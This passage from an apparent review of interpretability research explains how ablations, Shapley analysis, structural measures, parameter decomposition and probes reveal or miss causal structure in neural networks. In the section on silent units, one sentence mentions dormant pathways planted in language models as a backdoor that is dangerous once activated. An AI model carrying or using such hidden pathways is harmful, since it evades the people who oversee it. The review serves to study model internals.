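In that construction, no other component changes in response to the ablation, but in real language models other components often change in ways that offset part of the damage. This is called self-repair or the Hydra effect.

The best-studied case is the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where Name Mover heads write the answer. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main Name Movers. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To test whether the backups caused the recovery, the researchers ablated the Name Movers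 while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57.

Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method. They ablate each candidate in the intact model and again after removing the Name Movers, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, while the best ranking based on the intact model alone scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method scored only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing.

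The evidence is weaker where nobody has mapped the backups in advance. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve test cases involving several kinds of heads, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. In all eight of the other models tested, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

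Even the eight known backups do not all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads with activations from corrupted prompts, both before and after ablating the Name Movers. Three of the backups had almost exactly the same effect in both cases. A fourth head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the ablation. A fifth worked against the right answer before the ablation, with an effect of −0.36, and in favour of it afterwards, with an effect of 0.24.

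A reversal like this fits a different general explanation of self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components are counterweights that already oppose the main component before the ablation. Suppose a main component adds 3 to the score and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the main component adds, leaving 1.5. Ablating the main component removes both terms, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 3. The smaller drop looks like repair, although no part of the network has switched on.

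The two explanations make different predictions about a partial ablation. A backup that switches on should stay at its usual level until the loss is large enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. The researchers weakened the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured the contribution E of other components at each setting:

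E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the difference between true and false statements is removed, and −1 when the signal is replaced with that of the opposite answer. The constant "own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and a negative γ means the component is a counterweight. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

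These results are evidence against a sharp switch, at least for the components tested. They do not rule out a gentle curve, and the rule fails when the signal goes past full reversal. The researchers also chose most of the components for weights that promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Gong and colleagues' data fit the idea fairly well. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their contribution grew as more Name Movers were removed. If the account is right, researchers may be able to shortlist the compensating components without an ablation, because the alignment between a component's input weights and the main neurons' output predicted the size of γ, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

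### Dependence that does not carry through

An event can have causes on which it does not depend, so Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them. An example from the philosopher Ned Hall shows a problem with this definition. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, so the definition counts the boulder's roll as a cause of the survival, even though the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

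The same thing can happen with three units. Let R be 1 if the boulder rolls, let D copy R, and let the output L be 1 if D is 1 or R is 0. When R is 1, changing it to 0 changes D to 0, and changing only D to 0 changes L to 0. But changing R to 0 and recomputing D leaves L at 1. Dependence is not transitive, so a circuit diagram showing that A affects B and B affects the output does not establish that A affects the output.

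According to Mueller, if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C also depends on A whenever B lies on every path from A to C and A can bring about every value B can take. Single units and heads will seldom meet this condition because many other paths bypass them. The whole residual stream after a layer is a more plausible bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret easily.

Researchers who keep only components with a clear effect on the output lose some that explain how an intermediate step arises, but keeping every local dependence makes the circuit too large to understand. Mueller illustrates the first problem with Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists, for example predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. An earlier study had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the study's circuit contained nothing that led to this feature.

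Mueller repeated the search, scoring components by their effect on the feature's activation instead of on the model's output. The new circuit contained a chain of features that respond to particular numbers in layer 0, to lists of numbers in layer 1 and to increasing sequences in layer 2. A second chain led from commas to comma-separated lists of numbers. The search also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts in the dataset more than the way the model counts. Selecting components by their effect on the output can therefore leave out the origin of an important step. The missing features may still have affected the output, but too weakly to be kept in the earlier study.

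### A small network that plays Space Invaders

The most thorough comparison of single and multiple ablations is *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022). Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It played poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person, but it was small enough to study in full. They first removed each neuron and connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values by removing elements in combination, a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis.

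Removing either of two input neurons on its own did serious damage, while removing only neuron 0 had almost no effect. Yet the single connection whose removal did the most damage was a loop from neuron 0 to itself. This is puzzling because removing neuron 0 also removes that loop, along with the neuron's ten other connections.

The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron and its loop as the most important connection. It also gave a large negative value to the connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0, which single removals had shown to be unimportant. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, the network often selects neuron 0 over the other outputs, and the player stands still.

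| Connection from −4 to 0 | Loop on 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | normal |
| intact | removed | mostly frozen |
| removed | intact | normal |
| removed | removed | normal |

The excitation plays the same role as the boulder in the hiker's case, and the loop plays the same role as the ducking. Removing the loop alone ruins the play, but removing the other connection as well restores it. Neuroscientists have seen similar reversals in animals, where a second brain lesion undoes the impairment caused by the first.

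If normal play counts as 1 and frozen play as 0, the Shapley formula gives the loop +1/2 and the excitatory connection −1/2, the same signs that Fakhar and Hilgetag found. The connection's value is negative because it does harm, but only when the loop is missing. The intact network always has the loop, so removing the connection alone would not improve the player. A Shapley value averages a component's effect over many damaged versions of the network, which on average lack about half of the other parts. It can therefore point to an interaction that single removals hide, but it is a poor guide to what one change would do to the working network.

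Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations among the neurons' activities. The removals that changed the correlations most tended to reduce the score most, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. Checking the single removals against these correlations would therefore have made someone more confident in an incomplete account.

Reversals also occur in larger networks. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit therefore raise the logit difference while the circuit is working and lower it once the circuit is gone.

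### Changing two components together

Nobody can try every combination of changes in a large model, so it helps to know which interactions single changes can reveal. Kadu and colleagues analyse this for two connected components, A and B, with outputs summarised as the numbers a and b. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes, so the two values stay on the curve that links b to a. When a researcher patches B, A keeps its normal value, so the two values stay on the line where a is normal. Single patches therefore cannot distinguish two mechanisms that agree on both the curve and the line, even if they differ at other combinations of a and b.

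Suppose that B copies A and that both are normally 1. The output could be computed as a + b or as a + b + (a − 1)(b − a), where a and b are the values of A and B. Patching A to 0 also makes B 0, and both formulas give 0. Patching B to 0 while A stays at 1 gives 1 under both. The formulas differ only if the researcher sets A to 0 and holds B at 1, in which case the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

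To measure how much single patches can miss, Kadu and colleagues considered every polynomial of degree three or less as a possible formula for the output. With two components, such a polynomial has ten independent coefficients. If the link between the components is linear, single patches give four constraints along each of the two lines, but only seven are independent because the lines cross at the normal state. This leaves three of the ten dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and only 16 independent constraints, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

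These percentages apply only to idealised straight-line links. If the link is a normalisation step, which rescales activations, single patches miss only terms of degree five or higher. If it is a softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into proportions, they miss no polynomial term. The researchers examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and single patches never missed a cubic term completely. But they were often a weak test. In 171 runs, the interaction that the link between the layers made hardest to detect was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both layers together.

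These figures concern only how visible an interaction would be. To find out whether one exists, Kadu and colleagues propose a four-point test. Let Y(a, b) be the output with A set to a and B set to b, and let a₀ and b₀ be their normal values. For replacement values u and v, compute

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, b₀) − Y(a₀, v) + Y(a₀, b₀)

T is zero if replacing B has the same effect whether or not A has been replaced. For an OR gate with both inputs on and replacement values of 0, T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so T detects the overdetermination that both single ablations missed.

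On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, A and B typically interacted little. A was one of the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and B was a Name Mover. For this connection, mentioned earlier, the Name Mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Some settings gave larger deviations, with a median worst case of 17.4%. In a second experiment on 24 new prompts, the deviations stayed within both limits the researchers had set beforehand, although one limit was more than ten times the deviation first observed. The researchers could not establish whether these heads interact more than unrelated heads do, because most deviations for the unrelated heads were too close to numerical noise.

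Because the test held the Name Mover's output at chosen values, it shows only that the outputs of the two heads combine almost additively. S-Inhibition heads are known to work by changing what Name Movers output, and the test excludes that route. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute, ablating one S-Inhibition head roughly halved the effects of two heads that push against the right answer, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. The effect of a head's fixed output may therefore stay nearly the same when another head is changed, even if the effect of the head in normal operation does not.

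Fitting a model to the single patches could not replace running the joint ones. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic to single-patch data and used it to predict T, with a median error of 7.45 logits. Assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010.

### What joint interventions cost

The four-point test needs only two more runs for each pair of replacement values, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for each subset of two or more. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, and the full set of 144 heads in GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10⁴³.

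Sampling makes Shapley values practical to estimate. The game-playing network has 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion, combinations of connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag drew 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. To estimate interactions between pairs of connections, the researchers had to cut the number of orders to 100, which made the results less certain.

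A researcher who already knows part of the mechanism can remove that part and test the remaining components one at a time, as Gong and colleagues did. The number of tests then grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. But in a case of pure overdetermination, the researcher may not have a first component to remove. In a model with 144 heads, finding a redundant pair by ablation alone could mean testing all 10,296 pairs, and finding a redundant trio could mean testing 487,344 sets of three. Switching on one head at a time, using an input on which all the redundant heads are inactive, could find either group in 144 runs.

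## What wiring and weights show

Structural measures avoid the cost of testing components in combination, because they need no runs at all.

### Measures of wiring

Most structural measures come from graph theory, which treats a network as a set of nodes joined by connections. Colombo and Weinberger (2017), in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*, define several of them for brains, and the same definitions apply to artificial networks:

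- **Connection density** is the number of connections divided by the number possible.
- **Degree** is the number of connections a unit has.
- **Betweenness** counts the shortest paths between other units that pass through a given unit.
- **Weight size** is the absolute value of a connection's weight.
- **The largest strongly connected component** is the largest group of units in which a signal can travel from every unit to every other. It measures how much of the network takes part in feedback.

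An example network has a sensor S, three internal units A, B and D, and an output M. Its five connections are S→A with weight 1, A→B with weight 1, B→A with weight 0.5, B→M with weight 1, and D→M with weight 5. Five units could have 20 connections, not counting self-connections, so the density is 25%. The largest strongly connected component consists of A and B, which feed each other.

To compare these measures with causal effects, suppose each unit's value is the weighted sum of its inputs one step earlier. Everything starts at 0, and then S is 1 for one step. The signal passes to A, then B, then M. B also sends half its value back to A, so M receives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on at two-step intervals, for a total of 2. The last column below gives the drop in that total when a researcher holds the unit at 0.

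| Unit | Degree | Betweenness | Largest outgoing weight | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

S and D have the same degree and betweenness, but M depends entirely on S and not at all on D. Weight size is a worse guide to this dependence because it ranks D first.

### Complete weights and summaries of them

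The weights do contain everything needed to fill in the last column. In a linear network like this one, the effect of one unit on another along a given path is the product of the weights on that path, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. From S to M this gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If W is the matrix of weights and I the identity matrix, the same calculation for every pair of units at once is

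W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

provided that signals die away over time. Nobody has to run the network to obtain these numbers.

Real networks are not linear, but a similar rule holds for those built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is still a sum over paths, with constant terms treated as extra inputs, but a path counts only if every unit along it is on, meaning its weighted sum is positive. Which units are on depends on the input and can change when a researcher ablates something, so the researcher has to redo the calculation for each intervention.

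The complete weights determine every effect, so only a summary of them, such as degree or weight size, can give a different result from causal analysis. The results differ because the summary leaves out the input, the non-linearities or the longer paths.

Neuroscientists often illustrate the limits of wiring diagrams with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Colombo and Weinberger cite Matteo Carandini's observation that researchers have long known the more than 7,000 connections between its 302 neurons and still can hardly predict its behaviour. The comparison with artificial networks is loose, because a brain's wiring diagram omits the function that each neuron computes. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) describes a simulated agent for which the same distinction matters. Its wiring diagram did not reveal how it achieved a perfect score, but the logic functions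 of its units exactly described each unit's influence on the others. Colombo and Weinberger's more general point, that a complete diagram does not by itself reveal which connections matter for which behaviour, does apply to artificial networks.

Measures of wiring barely distinguish between units in many modern networks. When every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, all the units in a layer have the same degree. A feedforward network has no feedback, so its largest strongly connected component is always a single unit. Only the weights differ, and their sizes are partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant term by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Ablating the unit also has the same effect as before, even though its outgoing weights are a tenth of their former size.

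### Strong connections from silent units

The rescaling example suggests looking at a unit's inputs as well as its outputs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) defines a unit's contribution as its sensitivity to the input combined with its effect on the output. Even a unit with large outgoing weights contributes nothing on an input that leaves it at 0.

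In the five-unit network, the wiring alone shows that D is silent, because nothing feeds into it. The study of evolved agents removed such units from its diagrams, and noted that a researcher could also find them by forcing each one to 0 and then to 1 and checking whether performance changed. Silent units are harder to spot in a trained network, because they usually have many incoming connections and whether they are ever active depends on the data. For example, a unit in a language model that responds only to legal citations might have strong connections to the output but play no part in any arithmetic problem.

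Whether the large weight on D is misleading depends on the question. Holding D at 0 has no effect, but setting it to 1 for one step would raise M by 5, more than any other unit could. The weight shows what D could do, which matters to someone worried about unusual inputs. The silent pathways that Liu and Chen planted in language models were dangerous because of what they could do if activated.

### Influence without a direct connection

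S has no direct connection to M, but M depends completely on S. A researcher who measured influence by the weight between two units would record S's influence on M as zero.

Kayson Fakhar, who had compared single and multiple ablations in the Space Invaders network, studied this problem in an echo state network. In this type of recurrent network, the connections between hidden units are fixed, and training adjusts only a final layer that reads an answer from those units' activity. The researchers ablated units in many combinations and used the Shapley value to divide the influence on each unit among the others. In a July 2022 talk, *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, Fakhar reported that although the network was sparsely connected, every unit could influence others, often through intermediate units.

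That result counts against a simple kind of causal analysis as well as wiring. If every unit influences something, a list of which units have an effect is no more informative than a list of connections, and only the sizes of the effects can distinguish the units. Fakhar also concluded that full knowledge of the wiring did not give a complete causal account. This is true of connection strengths taken one pair at a time, but it cannot be true of the weights together with the rule each unit follows, because the simulated ablations used nothing else.

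The accompanying paper, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag's *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022), found that influence followed the direct connections in a badly tuned network but was largely unrelated to them in a well-tuned one. The scale of the weights could produce this difference. With weights of 0.2, a path of three connections passes on 0.2³, or 0.8%, of a signal, so only direct connections matter much. With weights of 0.9, it passes on 73%, and a unit can have many such paths to the same target. If this is what happened, structural measures would be least reliable in the networks that work best, though results from one kind of network with untrained connections are weak evidence for a general rule.

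Later work on models of whole brains seems to conflict with this. In his doctoral thesis, *A Game-theoretical Framework for Causal Inference* (2024), Fakhar concluded that structure largely determines how much one brain region influences another, and that more complicated models of each region added little. In *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, which reports the details, researchers simulated the human brain's large-scale wiring with a linear model and ablated regions in about seven billion combinations. Connection strength and influence had a correlation of 0.95 between directly connected regions. Some weakly connected pairs were exceptions, typically pairs of well-connected regions with many parallel routes between them.

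To predict influence between all regions, including those not directly connected, the researchers used formulas that add up every route and discount the longer ones. A standard formula explained 88% of the variation in influence, and another, with its discount fitted to the data, explained 99.7%. The close fit is not very surprising, because effects in a linear network are sums over paths. It is more impressive that two non-linear models of the regions produced nearly the same map of influence. The correlation between the best formula and the measured influence was 0.92 for the macaque but only 0.21 for the mouse, although the connections have a direction in both.

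The brain results and the echo state results are compatible if "structure" means the whole pattern of paths in the brain results and single connections in the echo state results. A summary of the wiring that includes indirect paths can approximate the measured effects, at least where the units respond almost linearly.

Centrality measures such as betweenness also look beyond a unit's immediate neighbours, but they don't account for how signals change along the way. *Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features* (van Elteren, Quax and Sloot, 2019) tested four of them on 16 random ten-node networks and a twelve-node network built from data on depression symptoms. Each node was either up or down and tended to match its neighbours, with some noise. The researchers nudged one node towards one state for a while and then released it. They measured the node's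 causal impact by adding up how far the probabilities of all the nodes' states differed from normal until the disturbance faded. The most central node generally didn't have the largest impact.

The ranking of nodes by impact, which the structural measures failed to predict, also depended partly on the strength of the intervention. Fixing nodes in one state, as most ablations do, could put a different node first than nudging them slightly. In one network, fixing a node also stopped the system from switching between its two usual patterns. None of the networks was a neural network trained for a task, and all their connections worked equally in both directions.

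Structural measures can agree with one another without agreeing with a measure of influence. *Multidimensional dynamical centrality from Green functions in complex networks* (2026) reports that, in a simulated network where a few nodes have most of the connections, four structural measures had correlations above 0.8 with one another. Degree, however, had a correlation of about −0.49 with a measure of influence based on how the network responds to a disturbance, so better-connected nodes tended to have less influence. In the human brain model, the corresponding correlations were positive. The same structural measure can therefore rank units roughly in order of influence in one system and roughly in reverse order in another, depending on what the units do with their inputs.

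### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides the weights into parts that add up to the original network, rather than summarising them. It uses ablations to decide where to make the divisions.

It relies on the fact that a network does not use all its weights on every input. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 3. There are many ways to write this matrix as a sum of two simpler ones, for example:

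[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

[2 0; 0 3] = [1 1; 1.5 1.5] + [1 −1; −1.5 1.5]

Here a semicolon separates the rows. If only one input is ever active at a time, the first split is better. On the input (1, 0), its second part contributes nothing, so a researcher can delete that part without changing the output, while the second split needs both parts. If the two inputs are always equal or opposite, the second split is better, because its second part contributes nothing on (1, 1) and its first part contributes nothing on (1, −1). The matrix is the same in both cases, so the weights alone cannot determine which split reflects how the network works.

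*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that automatically finds good ways to split a network's weights into parts. Each part is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one direction in the activations and writes its result along another. On each input, every part has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, a researcher can remove the part wholly or partly without changing the output, and if g is 1, the part must stay intact. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict these values. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the network's output. A second penalty pushes every g towards 0, and a third keeps the sum of the parts close to the original weights.

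The output must stay the same when any combination of unimportant parts is removed, which avoids some problems of ablating one component at a time. If two parts are each enough to produce the output, the method cannot label both unimportant, though the definition does not determine which of them should count as important. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as important.

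Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network passes five input features through two units. The method found five parts that matched the five columns of its weight matrix almost perfectly in direction and to within about 1% in length. Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 units, so each function has to be spread over several units. The method split the weights into these units into 100 parts, one for each function, but treated the weights out of them as a single block. An earlier method had divided that block into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute that division to a badly chosen setting in the earlier method, which is plausible, but they had not been sure of the right answer beforehand. Their own method also depends on a setting, the penalty on importance. If it is too weak, several parts respond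 to the same feature, and if it is too strong, the block breaks into too many pieces.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides weakening unimportant parts at random, they used an optimiser to search for the combination of removals that does the most damage, and trained the decomposition to withstand it. The result has 9,972 parts in use, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) are important at any one position in a text.

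These parts reproduce the model only approximately. The original model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts and 2.84 with unimportant parts weakened at random. Keeping only the important parts raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training computation, so the discarded parts account for much of what it learned.

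The decomposition also fails to meet its own definition when the search for harmful removals runs long enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after removal, which is 0 when nothing changes, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore severely disrupts the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but they do not consider the present level good enough to settle how faithful the parts are.

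Even so, the method found mechanisms in the attention layers that typically span several heads. A standard ablation of a single head would therefore remove parts of several mechanisms at once.

The researchers also compared causal importance with a more local measure, how strongly a part responds to the activations it receives. This measure combines the weights with the activity on a particular input, so it avoids the problem of silent units. But a part can respond strongly and still have little causal importance because later layers suppress its effect. Detecting this requires an ablation or a calculation that runs all the way to the output.

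When an explanation keeps the original weights, a researcher can use it to edit the model directly. Bushnaq and colleagues used the parts they had identified to rewrite by hand the weights that the model uses to predict words for emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they had predicted. They present this as a proof of concept in one small model.

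## What activity records and probes show

Recording activations while the network runs shows which units are active on a given input, which the weights alone do not show. This requires one ordinary run per input. Researchers then look for components whose activity varies with something of interest, such as the class of an image, the truth of a sentence or the activity of other units.

### Selective units

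Neuroscientists have long described neurons by their tuning, meaning the stimuli that make them respond most. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews how this approach has been applied to artificial networks. In networks that classify images, units in early layers typically respond to edges, those in later layers to textures, and those in the final layer to whole objects.

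Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured tuning with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on pictures of beds and 2 on everything else has a selectivity index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

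This formula doesn't depend on what happens after the unit, so in a feedforward network, setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to 0 would remove its effect on the output without changing its selectivity.

To test whether selective units matter more, Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images increased. In convolutional networks, they treated each feature map, a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places, as one unit. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.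 Mutual information, which can also be high for units that respond to several classes, predicted the increase in error no better. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that the result depends on how one measures damage. Their network recognises 365 kinds of scene, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points, so overall accuracy barely changes when a specialised unit is removed.

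For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The size of these drops is not very strong evidence, because the worst of 365 classes will look bad after almost any change. The match between the damaged classes and what the units responded to is more convincing. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs.

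Selectivity did predict the largest loss on a single class, but researchers disagree somewhat about how well. Zhou and colleagues call it a good predictor. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, call the correlation relatively weak, with a size of about 0.22, since many selective units were unimportant even for individual classes. A structural measure, the sum of the absolute weights into a unit, predicted both overall and single-class damage.

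Redundancy complicates these results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews later work, including a study by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues that confirmed the original finding for single ablations but found selectivity mildly beneficial when many units were removed at once. Results for language networks were also mixed. One study found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones, but another found that removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to label sentiment.

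Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing selectivity during training. The networks performed about as well as usual and sometimes better, so selectivity is largely unnecessary for good performance. A network that has learned selective units may still rely on them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data.

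### What a probe measures

Selectivity describes one unit at a time, whereas a probe can combine all the activations in a layer. A linear probe predicts a property from the score w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to make the predictions accurate. This training does not involve the later layers, so the probe can rely on activations that those layers do not use.

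Suppose units A and B both indicate whether a noun is plural, but A is noisier, and the later layers use only A. A probe trained on both units will give B the larger weight because B is more reliable. The probe will be accurate, but its largest weight will be on a unit that has no effect on the output.

A probe's accuracy may also reflect the probe's own ability to learn. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which probes did better than chance even on labels with no linguistic meaning.

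A failed probe can also be informative. If no classifier can recover a property from a layer, later layers cannot be getting it from that layer. But a linear probe's failure rules out only linear encodings, and a badly trained probe's failure rules out very little.

### Removing what a probe finds

Amnesic probing turns a probe into an intervention. Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction it used from the activations:

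h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

For example, if the activation is h = (3, 4) and the probe's direction is w = (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 4), and the probe's score no longer depends on the input. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the model's last step, which predicts words, on the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

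The model predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table shows four of the six properties they studied.

| Property | Guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 32% | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 86% | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
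| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 7% | 12% |

The probe for phrase starts beat guessing by 26 points, and the probe for named entities by only 7. But removing named-entity information lowered the model's score by 11 points, while removing phrase-start information did not lower it. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.085, though six is too few to estimate a correlation with any precision.

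The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the method removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random also severely reduced accuracy. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that the model uses this information. They report that accuracy recovered to 74% when they supplied the grammatical labels separately and retrained the final step, though the retraining may account for part of the recovery.

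The finding about phrases also has limits. The researchers removed information about phrase boundaries just before the model predicted a word, so earlier layers may already have used it. The model's input also included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, normal accuracy was 58%. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 percentage points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for the corresponding random removals. The model therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly in the setting it was trained for.

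### A transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching at every layer of a vision transformer. They trained it to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did without error. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Theirs also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and supplies the final answer.

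In one pair of images, the first contained a square and a rectangle, and the second only the square. Copying the rectangle's activation from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In middle layers, copying the square's activation had the same effect, even though the square appears in both images. By that stage, the square's token must have carried information about the rest of the image. Copying activations from the second image into the first changed the answer from 2 to 1.

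Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. The probes and the patches often disagreed:

| Token and layers | How well a probe recovers the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | weakly | changes the answer |
| Object, final layers | over 90% | none |
| Class token, middle layers | over 90% | none |
| Class token, final layers | high | changes the answer |

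The object tokens in the final layers are the clearest example of information that is decodable but unused. The architecture partly explains this, because the answer comes from the class token, and an object token can affect it only if a later attention step moves information to the class token. After the last such step, no route remains, which a researcher could infer from the architecture alone. In the layers just before it, a route exists, and only the patching showed that it made no difference to the answer.

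The weak decoding in the middle layers is less surprising given that the probe had to identify the exact count, whereas patching only had to change the answer from one number to another. Copying the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The rectangle's token apparently carried only a rough indication of the count, which is consistent with the probe's poor accuracy. The probes were also trained on only about 750 images, and more data might have improved them.

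The patching result also doesn't prove that the class token's early count is useless. The object tokens in the patched run still carry information from the original image, and later attention steps can write it into the class token again. This could hide the effect of the patch, just as ablating a unit may have little effect when its duplicate is intact. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the class token at this stage, but they call the explanation preliminary. Patching the class token and the object tokens together would be a better test.

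They also point out that patching shows that the square's activation can change the answer, but not whether that activation contains a count or some intermediate signal. A probe can help distinguish these two possibilities.

### A probe for truth

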